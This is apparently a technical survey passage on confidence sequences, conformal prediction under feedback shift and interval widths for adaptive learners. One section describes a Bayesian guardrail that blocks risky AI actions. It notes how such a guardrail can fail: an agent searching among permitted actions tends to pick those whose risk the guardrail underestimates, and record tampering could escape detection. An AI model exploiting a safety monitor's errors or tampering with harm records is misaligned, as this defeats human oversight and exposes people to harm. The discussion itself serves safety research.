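The same Bayesian calculation can give a guarantee at every fixed truth, if the analyst reads it differently. For each possible value θ, divide its prior density by its posterior density after t observations:

R_t(θ) = prior(θ) / posterior_t(θ).

At the true value θ*, this prior-posterior ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. To see why, rewrite R_t(θ*) using the formula for the posterior. It is the average, over the prior, of Q(θ)/Q(θ*). When an outcome y arrives, each of these ratios is multiplied by q_θ(y)/q_θ*(y), where q_θ(y) is the probability of y if θ is the true value. Since y really has probability q_θ*(y), the expected multiplier is

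Σ q_θ*(y) × q_θ(y)/q_θ*(y) = Σ q_θ(y) = 1.

By Ville's inequality, the posterior density at the true value θ* has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to one-twentieth of the prior density there. This holds under any rule for choosing data, because the learner makes each choice before y arrives. An analyst who doesn't know θ* can keep every value whose posterior density is still above one-twentieth of its prior density, and the values kept form a 95% confidence sequence.

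In the foregone-conclusion example, suppose the analyst uses the standard normal prior. After 100 observations, the 95% posterior interval excludes zero if the average is at least 1.97 standard errors from zero. The confidence sequence excludes zero only if the average is at least 3.27 standard errors away. If the true mean is zero and the analyst uses the confidence sequence, the experimenter has at most a 5% chance of ever getting the result she wants.

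The prior need not describe anyone's beliefs, but the analyst has to fix it before seeing the data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, call it a "working" prior. In their example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and after 61 draws they can conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green. The confidence sequence is narrowest when the prior is concentrated near the truth, and it widens but stays valid when the prior is badly wrong. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) shows more generally that the width depends on how much probability the prior gave to the observed data.

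Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, apply the ratio to Bayesian optimisation. In this setting, a learner searches for the lowest point of an unknown function by measuring it at one input after another, using a posterior over functions to choose each input. In one simulation, the prior assumed the wrong kind of function. The ordinary posterior band was already narrow and inaccurate after three measurements, and it was still inaccurate after 60. The confidence sequence was very wide at first and narrowed as measurements came in.

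That robustness covers only errors in the prior. The noise model must still be correct. The analyst must also limit the possible functions, for example by bounding how steep they can be, because otherwise measurements at some inputs would give no information about the function elsewhere. If the prior is right, the robust band is wider than the ordinary posterior band, and the extra width is unnecessary.

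### An oracle that blocks harmful actions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same martingale to limit the risk an AI system takes. Before the system acts, a separate program, the guardrail, estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The correct probability depends on which theory of the world is true, but the guardrail has only a posterior over theories.

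When data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. An agent's actions change what it observes, so its data don't meet this condition, and the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore let each theory assign probabilities to entire sequences of observations, including any dependence on the past. They assume the theories can be listed one by one and that the true theory is on the list with prior probability p above zero.

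One divided by the true theory's posterior probability is then a supermartingale that starts at 1/p, where p is the theory's prior probability. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δp. For example, if p is 1% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior probability never falls below 0.05%.

The guardrail uses this to select a set of theories. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. That combined probability is at most one, so if α is less than δp, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper limit on the true harm probability.

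For example, suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The risk of an action is 1% under the first two and 90% under the third. Averaging over the posterior gives a risk of about 5.5%. The guardrail drops the third theory and estimates 1% when α is 0.1, but keeps that theory and estimates 90% when α is 0.04.

The limit on α is the main practical difficulty, because nobody knows p, and a longer list of theories usually makes p smaller. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a ten-armed bandit that "explodes" if a reward is too high. With 1,024 equally likely theories about how the arms' features determined their rewards, a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005.

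The experiment used 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each setting. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that used the posterior average. At large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The prior in this test was correct by design, so the results don't show what happens when the true theory is missing from the list.

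Data can't distinguish between some theories. For example, one theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when harm is *recorded*. As long as the recording system works, they make identical predictions, so their relative probabilities never change. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories, so it can treat tampering with the records as harmful before any tampering has occurred.

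### Neural networks have only approximate posteriors

All these results need an exact posterior. A computer can calculate one for the ten-arm bandit by checking all 1,024 theories, but a large neural network has far too many possible settings to check. Engineers therefore use approximations, and an approximate posterior need not have the martingale property. If each update understated the true theory's posterior probability by 1%, the errors alone would push the prior-posterior ratio past 20 after about 300 updates, and the confidence sequence would exclude the true theory without any evidence against it.

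Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior directly, which would be fast enough to use before each action. They also suggest working with partial theories, because a complete one would be too large. They don't yet have a way to correct for the network's mistakes. These mistakes would do more harm than random ones, because an agent that searches for rewarding actions among those the guardrail permits will tend to find the ones whose risk the network has underestimated.

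## The view that prediction sets can be corrected for the shift the learner causes

A neural network's uncertainty estimates may be wrong, but anyone with labelled data can measure how far off its past predictions were. Conformal prediction uses those errors to build a set of plausible labels for the next case. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gave the standard account in a 2005 book. The method works with any model and any sample size and needs no prior. Its usual proof fails when a learner picks the next case. Since 2019, several groups have tried to repair the proof by weighting some past errors more than others.

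### Nine errors and a tenth patient

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days each patient will stay. Staff try it on nine patients whose records played no part in its training. The sizes of its errors, in order, are

0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.5 days.

The model predicts a stay of 10 days for a tenth patient, and the staff want an 80% prediction set. If all ten patients are random draws from one population, the tenth patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, which happens when it is no larger than 4.2 days, the eighth smallest of the nine known errors. The set therefore runs from 5.8 to 14.2 days.

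A 90% set would use the ninth error and extend 6.5 days on each side. A 95% set would have to include every possible length of stay, because the tenth error has a 10% chance of being the largest, in which case the other nine put no upper limit on it.

A bad model makes larger errors and gets wider sets, but the coverage stays the same. The argument does require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten patients must be equally probable. Suppose the hospital instead uses an active learner, which selects the tenth patient because the model's prediction for her is the most uncertain. Her error probably ranks near the top of the list, and the 80% set then contains the true outcome less than 80% of the time.

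### Weights for a shift known in advance

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) dealt with the simplest kind of shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The new cases come from a different mix of inputs, but someone fixed that mix beforehand, and the relation of label to input is the same as before. Each case gets a weight,

w(x) = probability of x in the new mix / probability of x in the old mix.

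Suppose a third of the hospital's patients are over 70, and the three in the sample had errors of 2.7, 4.2 and 6.5 days. In a new ward, two-thirds of patients are over 70, so each older patient has a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. If the next patient is over 70, the ten weights add up to 11. Her error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest error at which the running total of the weights reaches 80% of 11, or 8.8. The weights for errors up to 4.2 days add up to 7.0, and those for errors up to 6.5 days add up to 9.0, so the set extends 6.5 days on each side instead of 4.2.

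The calculation uses how often each kind of patient appears and nothing about how long patients stay. It gives no useful answer if the next case is too unlike the past ones. If she belonged to a group that is five times as common in the new ward, her weight of 5 would be 36% of a total of 14. The known errors would make up only the other 64%, short of the required 80%, so the set would include every possible stay.

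### When the data shape the next case

When a learner chooses its own data, the new mix depends on the data it already has. Suppose a protein engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, fits a model and asks it to propose a brighter one. If measurement noise made one protein look too bright, the model overrates similar sequences and tends to propose them. The error on the new protein then depends on the errors in the old data, and weights that treat the new mix as fixed don't account for that dependence.

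Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues named this situation feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). The first data are independent draws, and they determine a new distribution of inputs, but labels depend on inputs in the same way as before. The solution is to imagine each old protein in the place of the new one. To weight protein i, the engineer tentatively assigns the new protein a brightness, adds it to the data, removes protein i, and refits the model. The weight is the probability that the refitted model would propose protein i, divided by the probability that the original sampling would produce it. The prediction set contains every tentative brightness whose error is small enough relative to the weighted errors.

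Fannjiang and colleagues prove that these sets reach the stated coverage after one round of feedback, for any model. The design rule can depend on the data in any way that ignores their order. With 96 measured proteins and 111 candidate values for the brightness, the basic procedure requires fitting the model 97 × 111, or 10,767, times. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, 97 fits are enough because each prediction is a linear function of the candidate value.

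If an engineer has plenty of data, it is easier to fit the model on one half and measure errors on the other. Once the model is fixed, the second half is independent of the new protein, so the 2019 weights are valid again. This works for only one round, because in later rounds the data for measuring errors include proteins that earlier models chose.

They tested the method on fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions, with two options at each. Laboratory measurements existed for all 8,192 combinations, so the true brightness of any design was known. The design rule picked sequences with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0, it picks at random. At λ = 6, a sequence whose prediction is 0.5 higher is about 20 times as likely to be chosen. Raising λ moves the designs away from the training proteins, which gives the designs larger weights and tends to widen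 their prediction sets. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using this trade-off between predicted brightness and set width to select a design algorithm's settings, but that selection raises a new problem.

### Valid sets for any distribution

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the argument to many rounds by asking a more general question. Suppose someone puts all the cases, old and new, into a bag and shuffles them. How probable is it that case i arrived last? If f is the joint probability density of the whole sequence, the answer is

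w_i = (sum of f over the orderings that put case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Under exchangeability, every ordering has the same density, so each of the n + 1 cases gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), as in the hospital example. Without exchangeability the weights can differ, but the last error is still a draw from the bag with the weights as its probabilities, so it falls at or below the weighted 90% point at least 90% of the time. Treating the new case's own error as infinite can only raise the threshold, so a set built from these weights has at least 90% coverage for any joint density.

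On its own, the theorem has little practical use. With 32 starting points and one new case, there are 33! orderings, or about 9 × 10³⁶. The analyst would also have to know f, but anyone who knew f would already know the distribution of the next label and wouldn't need conformal prediction.

The theorem becomes useful when most of f cancels. As in Bibaut and Kallus's formula, the density is a product of the learner's choice probabilities and the probabilities of the labels given the inputs. If the relation of label to input is fixed, the label probabilities contribute the same factor in every ordering, because each input keeps its own label. That factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the unknown outcome model cancels. Only the learner's own query probabilities remain, and the learner can look those up. In a Bayesian posterior, by contrast, the learner's choices cancel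 and the analyst must model the outcomes.

For example, a bag might hold two patients, one younger and one older. The learner draws its first patient at random, with younger and older equally likely. After seeing the younger patient's result, it would pick the older one next with probability 0.9. After seeing the older patient's result, it would pick the younger one next with probability 0.4. The two orderings have probabilities proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.4, so the older patient came last with probability 0.45/0.65, or 69%.

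The learner has to randomise its queries, as it does for off-policy intervals. If it always queries the case with the highest uncertainty, most other orderings have zero probability. The new case then usually gets all the weight, so the prediction set includes every label.

Even with the cancellation, exact weights soon require too much computation. Starting from 32 random points, the number of terms after five queries is 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or about 52 million. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the last few queries, and they call the number of queries kept the depth. In a timing test that began with 16 calibration points, computing the weights took 1.6 milliseconds at depth 3 and 14 seconds at depth 6. The coverage theorem applies to the exact weights, so the support for the shortened ones comes from experiments.

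### Protein design and active learning

Prinster and colleagues compared their sets with ordinary unweighted ones and with the one-round correction. In active learning, they also compared them with adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its sets after each miss. The target coverage was 90% for every method.

| Task | Starting data | Length and repetitions | Multi-round weights | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
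| Protein design, ridge regression | 32 proteins | 5 steps, 1,000 seeds | Above 90% at every step (depth 2) | Both fell below 90%; the one-round correction did so at steps 2 to 4 |
| Protein design, neural network | 32 for training, 32 for calibration | 10 steps, 500 seeds | Reached 90% at every step (depths 3 and 4) | Both fell below 90% |
| Active learning, four datasets | 64 for training, 16 for calibration | 70 steps, 350 seeds | Kept to 90% on all four (depth 3) | All three fell below 90% |

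The one-round correction was valid at the first step, as its theorem guarantees, but lost coverage at the second, when the data already included a protein that the model had chosen. The multi-round sets were wider than the one-round sets at the steps where the one-round sets lost coverage, and about as wide elsewhere. In the active-learning experiments, the learner favoured cases with high predicted variance. The four datasets covered aircraft noise, crime rates, medical spending and blog comments.

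In the neural-network task, the competing methods did worse when they started with more data. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a better model leads to more extreme designs, and the average brightness of the designs did rise. A designer therefore can't count on a larger first batch to make the correction unnecessary.

In the neural-network task, both the multi-round and the one-round weights occasionally produced infinitely wide sets. These sets include every label and therefore always cover the truth, so high coverage partly reflects cases in which the method gave no information.

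The learner can avoid infinite sets by limiting its choices. A set becomes infinite when the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, so Prinster and colleagues capped the query probabilities to keep the new case's weight below that level. With 16 calibration points of equal weight, the cap lets the learner favour a new case by a factor of at most about 1.8. With 100 points the factor is about 11, so the learner can explore more freely as data accumulate. Over the same 70 steps, the cap removed every infinite interval without reducing coverage. The model's error sometimes fell more slowly at first but ended at a similar level on most datasets.

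### Choosing a policy by its sets

So far, the prediction sets describe a learner whose rule is fixed. An engineer will also want to use them to choose the rule, for example by picking the most aggressive design setting that still looks safe. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this voids the earlier guarantee, which holds for each fixed rule separately. The best estimate usually reflects some luck, as with the winning arm of a bandit, so the chosen rule may break the limit even though its estimate is within it.

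Their method starts from a safe policy, one whose true risk is already within the user's limit, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. It mixes them by capping the ratio between their probabilities at a number β. The new probability of each action is proportional to

min(optimised probability, β × safe probability).

Suppose the safe policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the optimised policy takes them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. With β = 2, the smaller of twice the safe probability and the optimised probability is 0.10 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, and these rescale to 20%, 60% and 20%. Action C, which the safe policy rarely takes, falls from 60% under the optimised policy to 20%. With β at 0.125 the result is the safe policy, and with β at 12 or more it is the optimised one. A system can act on the β = 2 mixture without retraining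 either policy. It draws an action from the optimised policy, always accepts A or B, accepts C one time in six, and draws again after each rejection.

The method then searches for β, starting from the safest value. At each value, it reweights past actions to estimate the risk of the capped policy, counting the next action as the most harmful possible. It stops before the estimate first exceeds the limit. With nine past actions of equal weight and a limit of 20%, at most one of the nine may have caused harm, because the next action counts as a second harmful case out of ten.

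If α is the limit and harm is scored from 0 to B, the guarantee is

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one past case were different. For a limit of 20%, a B of 1 and an ε of 0.05, the bound is 24%. The user therefore gets the stated limit plus a margin, and the margin is small only if no single case has much influence on β. Capping the ratio helps here, because doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action.

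Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments.

**Medical answers.** A language model had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and a filter removed its low-confidence claims to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share. If an answer contains two true claims and one false one, and the model is most confident in the false one, tightening the filter raises the share from a third to a half and then to 100%. Earlier methods of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss, assume that a stricter setting never increases the loss. The new search kept the false share within all 20 limits tested, from 0.5% to 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as the rival methods. The questions came from random splits of a fixed dataset, so the experiment tests how the search handles such losses,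 not how it handles a shift that a learner caused.

In the active learning test, the learner started with 48 records and chose ten more from data on robot arms, aircraft noise or medical spending. Unusual records, which an uncertainty-seeking learner prefers, were likely to violate an artificial constraint. The method kept violations to the 20% limit while prediction error fell. On some datasets, the error ended lower than it did without any control on violations.

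In a simulation of protein engineering where many sequences are unusable, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. The share of unusable proposals quickly rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit when control was applied. The controlled search also found slightly better sequences, apparently because it wasted fewer trials, but only under some limits above 60%. Few people would call those limits safe, so the experiment doesn't show that strict limits can be imposed without making the search worse.

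The exact weights again require too much computation. The experiments treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the next action's largest weight from a sample, and the theorem doesn't cover either shortcut. The guarantee holds only on average over situations, just like the coverage of a prediction set.

### Adjusting after each miss

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that needs no query probabilities in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It sets a working miss rate a_t for each step, builds a set from past errors at that rate, and updates the rate once the label arrives:

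a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and miss_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the set includes every label, so it can't miss and the rate rises again. If the rate reaches one or more, the set is empty, so it must miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps then gives

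|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ) / (γT).

This bound holds for every possible sequence of data, with no assumption about probability. The learner may choose its data deterministically, and the relation between input and label may change. Even an opponent who reacts to each prediction, like the one in Oakes's argument against guaranteed calibration, can't violate the bound, because no label can fall outside a set that contains every possible label.

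The guarantee is correspondingly weak. A procedure that outputs the set of all possible labels nine times, then an empty set, and repeats this forever has exactly 90% coverage in the long run, but none of its sets would help a doctor. The method of Gibbs and Candès usually does much better, but its theorem doesn't rule out such behaviour. The method also reacts only after misses, which may cluster when the learner moves to an unfamiliar kind of case.

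The bound is useful only after many steps. With a target and starting rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, it limits the gap to 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 steps. After 70 steps the limit is 260 percentage points, which rules out no possible result. The poor result in the 70-step active-learning experiment is therefore unsurprising and doesn't contradict the theorem. A larger γ tightens the bound, but in a 25-step test by Prinster and colleagues on the aircraft-noise data, larger values made coverage worse. They suggest that each correction was out of date by the time it applied, because the calibration data kept changing.

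### When labels respond to predictions

The weighted methods all require the relation between input and label to stay fixed, since otherwise the unknown outcome model doesn't cancel. This assumption is reasonable for proteins, because a sequence is equally bright whoever proposes it, but it is less safe for people. If a hospital sends more nurses to patients with long predicted stays, those patients may leave sooner, so the predictions would change the labels. The relation can also appear to change if the learner picks patients using information that the recorded features omit. Conformal test martingales can detect such changes, but they don't restore the lost coverage.

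Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that influence what they predict in *Performative Prediction*. They let the whole distribution of data depend on the model in use, and asked what happens if its owner keeps retraining it on the latest data. Suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a road, and a longer forecast sends drivers elsewhere, so that

average travel time = 60 − 0.5 × forecast.

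A forecast of 60 minutes leads to an average travel time of 30. Retraining changes the forecast to 30, which attracts drivers and raises the average to 45. The next forecasts are 45 and 37.5, and the sequence settles at 40, where the forecast matches the travel times it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. With a stronger response, such as an average of 88 − 1.2 × forecast, the stable forecast is still 40, but each retraining moves any other forecast further from it.

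A conformal set can miss every outcome before retraining settles. Suppose actual times vary by up to 3 minutes around their average. While the forecast is 30 minutes, the app records times between 42 and 48. It then retrains to a forecast of 45, which is within 3 minutes of every recorded time, and gives a set from 42 to 48. But drivers respond to the new forecast, and the times now fall between 34.5 and 40.5, all outside the set. Weights can't correct this because the road and the time of day haven't changed, so every weight equals one.

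Near the stable point, the problem shrinks with each retraining, and once the forecast stops changing, past errors describe future ones again. A stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one, since a different forecast might produce travel times that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and the best model are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. Self-play may never reach a stable point. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that always switches to whatever beats its last version cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever.

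## How much wider valid intervals must be

An interval for the mean of a single arm must extend about three standard errors on each side, instead of two, to be valid under every sampling rule. Proved intervals are wider still when a learner estimates many related quantities from the same data, for example when it predicts a patient's response from ten features or searches a continuous range of machine settings. They can then be several times as wide as ordinary intervals. Statisticians have disagreed about whether adaptive collection makes this extra width necessary or better proofs would remove it.

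### The self-normalised bound

In a linear model, each response is a weighted sum of a list of features x, plus noise. The learner doesn't know the weights and uses earlier responses to pick each x. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved the standard bound for this setting in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011).

The bound uses two running totals. The vector S adds up noise × features over all observations, so it measures how far noise has pushed the estimate in each direction. The matrix V starts at V₀, which is λ² times the identity matrix, and gains xxᵀ with each observation, so it measures how much data the learner has in each direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every sample size at once,

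SᵀV⁻¹S ≤ R² × (2 log(1/δ) + log(det V / det V₀)),

where R is the scale of the noise. The name "self-normalised" refers to V, which scales the noise and itself depends on the learner's choices. The proof averages martingales over a Gaussian curve, as in the interval for one arm, but each bet now has a direction as well as a size. With a single feature that is 1 when the learner pulls an arm and 0 otherwise, the result is exactly that earlier interval.

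Chowdhury and Gopalan extended the bound in 2017 to an unknown function f that need not be linear. The analyst picks a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related, and fits a Gaussian process, which gives a posterior mean μ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x) at every input x. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ [B + (R/λ) × √(2 log(1/δ) + g)] × σ(x), for every x at once.

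The symbols have these meanings:

- B is an upper limit on the norm of f, which measures how large and how rough the function is. This term allows for the way the fit shrinks estimates towards zero.
- R is the noise scale. The tails of the noise must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R.
- λ is the regularisation parameter, which is the noise standard deviation that the Gaussian process assumes.
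- δ is the permitted probability of failure.
- g is the maximal information gain, the most that n observations could reveal about the function.

The quantity g is the largest value of log det(I + K/λ²) over all choices of n inputs, where K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of inputs. Suppose λ is 1 and the kernel between an input and itself is 1. A thousand observations at one input give a value of log 1,001, or 6.9. A thousand inputs give 1,000 × log 2, or 693, if the kernel between any two different inputs is 0.

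The function f is fixed, and the Gaussian process is only a working prior that supplies the centre and the shape of the interval.

### Where a multiplier of seven comes from

Suppose there are ten features, every feature vector has length 1, and the learner makes 1,000 observations, with R = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The information gain is at most 10 × log 101, or 46.2, which the learner reaches by spreading its data evenly over ten directions. Adding 2 log 20 and taking the square root gives about 7.2, so the interval extends B + 7.2 posterior standard deviations on each side. An ordinary interval for one point in a fixed design extends 1.96 standard deviations.

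| What the 95% guarantee covers | Multiplier, leaving out B |
|---|---|
| One point named in advance, fixed design | 1.96 |
| Every point at once, fixed design | 4.3 |
| Every point and every sample size, any selection rule | 7.2 |
| The same error by a proof method from 2010, at one sample size | about 350 |

Nearly half of the gap between 1.96 and 7.2 comes from covering every point at once, which would require the same widening without any adaptive choices. The rest comes from adaptive selection and the freedom to stop at any time. With B left out, the learner would need about 21 times as many observations to make the 7.2 interval as narrow as the 1.96 one, partly because g keeps growing.

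An analyst can often get slightly narrower intervals by using the determinant of the actual data instead of the worst case. If the learner took 910 observations in one direction and ten in each of the other nine, the multiplier would be 5.9.

The last row of the table shows why people suspected that the proofs made the intervals wider than necessary. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared their result with a bound that follows from 2010 work by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis. With these numbers, the older bound gives about 350. Almost all of that width was an artefact of the proof, so some of the remaining 7.2 might have been too.

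### The cost for a single coefficient

Showing that a width is necessary requires finding a selection rule that makes narrower intervals fail. *Near-Optimal Inference in Adaptive Linear Regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) does this for one coefficient, or one weighted sum of coefficients, in a model with d features. It divides the squared error by the variance that the same feature vectors would give in a fixed design, a ratio that averages 1 when the design really is fixed.

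They proved that with at least two features and enough data, some selection rule raises the ratio to at least a constant times d log n for every estimator, even one designed with full knowledge of the rule. The error in a single coefficient can therefore grow by a factor of about √(d log n), the same growth as in the self-normalised bound. With only one feature, log log n replaces log n, so the error grows much less.

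They also proved that, whatever the selection rule, no method that is valid for all possible weights can have a smaller worst-case average width than the ordinary fixed-design intervals. Adaptive collection can make valid intervals wider than these.

A factor of √d is large when there are many features, but few learners choose all of them. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a learner that chooses k features adaptively while the other d − k arrive at random, independently of the past and of the chosen features. With enough data, the relative squared error for a chosen feature's coefficient grows like k × log n, regardless of d.

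Suppose a clinic records 50 features of each patient but uses only three of them, together with past results, to choose a treatment. The treatment and those three features count as adaptive, so 4 of the 51 variables are adaptive (k = 4, d = 51). The factor in the interval's width falls from √51, about 7.1, to √4 = 2. The analyst doesn't need to know how the clinic chooses, but the other 47 features must be independent of the four adaptive variables.

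### A rule that makes noise accumulate

Kernel methods have no fixed number of features, and g can grow much faster than log n. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, asked whether intervals for these methods need the √g term. In a fixed design, an interval for one point needs only B + (R/λ) × √(2 log(2/δ)), without g. They expected that intervals for an adaptive design could replace √g with a term that depends only on the number of inputs and on log n.

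The question also mattered for the learners themselves. GP-UCB, a common algorithm for Bayesian optimisation, measures next wherever the upper end of the interval is highest. The standard proof limits its total regret after n rounds to about g × √n. Under Matérn kernels, which describe functions of limited smoothness, g can grow faster than √n, and the limit then exceeds n and is uninformative. With the smoothness parameter at 5/2, the proof already gives no useful limit for five inputs.

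Lattimore's *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (2023) established how much wider valid intervals must be in a version of the problem where observations arrive in a continuous stream. His construction steers the sampling so that errors add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose that

response = θ₁ × a + θ₂ + noise,

where the learner chooses the setting a. In truth both weights are zero, so every response is pure noise. The learner starts with a = 0, and after round t it lowers the next setting by the latest response divided by t + 1. If round 10 gives a response of +1.1, all later settings are 0.1 lower, which leaves the setting in round 10 high by comparison. If the response is −1.1, the later settings are 0.1 higher and the setting in round 10 looks low. In both cases high settings go with high responses, and a regression finds a positive slope.

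Lattimore ran 1,000 simulations of this rule, each with 100,000 observations. The estimates of θ₁ clustered around 1, although the true value was zero. His formula for the continuous version implies a typical error of at least 3.1 standard errors here, so an ordinary 95% interval would usually miss the true value. The self-normalised multiplier is about 4.5, so a better proof could not reduce it by much.

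The rule picks settings at which two explanations both predict a response of about zero. In one, both weights are zero, and in the other, θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ offsets it. In the continuous version, the data never change the odds between the two explanations, so no estimator can tell them apart. The matrix V still grows, and the standard error shrinks as if the data were informative about θ₁.

### The answer for separate observations

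Real experiments produce separate observations, but Lattimore had only simulated that case for kernels. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, November 2026) supplied the proof. Each input has two parts, a number a between −1 and 1 and an angle b, and the true function is −B × a. The design visits the same evenly spaced angles in 20 passes and sets a at each visit from a weighted sum of past noise.

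They then looked at one point, with a = 1 and b = 0, which they fixed before seeing any data. For large enough n, the error there is at least a constant times (B + (R/λ)√g) posterior standard deviations, with probability at least 6/11. This matches the proved upper bound up to constants, so no formula that replaces √g with powers of log n can be valid for every kernel and every design.

The multiplier can grow quickly with the amount of data, n. For the roughest functions in the family, g grows almost like n, and for smoother ones more slowly. At a smoothness of 1, g grows like √n, so the multiplier grows like n^(1/4), and 10,000 times as much data makes it about ten times as large.

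The theorem describes how the required width grows, but gives little guidance about the width needed at ordinary sample sizes. With smoothness, R and λ all equal to 1 and the B term left out, the constants in the proof guarantee an error above 1.96 posterior standard deviations only after about 28 trillion observations. Those constants are probably far from the best possible, since large errors appeared much sooner in Lattimore's simulations.

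The proof also depends on a kernel with a linear part, because the design steers the estimate of that part's coefficient. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the same result holds without a linear part for the kernels people commonly use, such as the Matérn kernel or the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions. The result also covers only intervals centred on the usual posterior mean, so another estimator might allow narrower ones.

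### Steering rules and ordinary learners

These designs were built to make an estimate fail, and few learners resemble them. Hu and Simchi-Levi's rule subtracts the true function from each response to recover the noise, which a learner could do only if it already knew the function. The rule also keeps a close to zero, while a learner looking for high values would soon move to a = −1, where −B × a is highest.

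Lattimore suspects that the matrix V may be close to deterministic in bandits whose contexts don't change. Narrower intervals would then be valid, for much the same reason that stable algorithms can use ordinary ones. He is more hesitant about contextual bandits, especially if an opponent picks the contexts. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that their theorem doesn't rule out GP-UCB avoiding the bad designs, but nobody has yet shown in general that it does.

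As with batched least squares, a learner can also avoid the problem by fixing its inputs one batch at a time. The algorithms with the best proved regret for kernels work in this or a similar way. However, Lattimore notes that such changes generally worsen performance in practice.

Simulations with more ordinary learners suggest that intervals with proven guarantees are wider than necessary. Khamaru and colleagues tested them on two equally good arms with 1,000 observations, and the intervals contained the true mean in every run at every confidence level tested. The ordinary intervals missed too often on one side, so some widening was necessary. Lin and colleagues assigned treatments according to the sign of the current estimated effect. With 50 features and 500 observations, the intervals from a concentration bound were too wide to fit on their plot. Lattimore has reported a mistake in the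 proof of the 2017 theorem by Lattimore and Szepesvári that gave this bound, so even those intervals may lack a guarantee.

Many users of Bayesian optimisation set the multiplier by hand, often at around 2. They rarely know B, and a large multiplier makes the learner measure inputs just because they are uncertain. But the smaller multiplier gives up protection against contrived designs, and it can also leave the intervals unlikely to all hold at once. In the ten-feature example, even with a fixed design, intervals of two standard errors contain the truth at a point named in advance about 95% of the time, but at every point at once only about 5% of the time. GP-UCB compares the upper ends of the intervals at all inputs, and its regret proof needs all the intervals to hold at once.

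The search may still find a good setting, because a learner can choose well even with intervals that are too narrow. But an engineer who uses the lower end of such an interval to certify that a setting is strong enough has no 95% guarantee.

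## Whether the assumptions hold inside a running system

An interval of any width is valid only if its assumptions are true. Sceptics accept the proofs but doubt that the assumptions describe a system that keeps updating itself. Their most direct evidence comes from the alarms engineers attach to deployed models. These alarms are supposed to have a known limit on false alarms.

### From errors to an alarm

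The alarm in question is a conformal test martingale, a series of bets against the hypothesis that a stream of data is exchangeable. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes how it works and suggests using it to decide when to retrain a model. It has three steps:

1. Give each new case a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's error.
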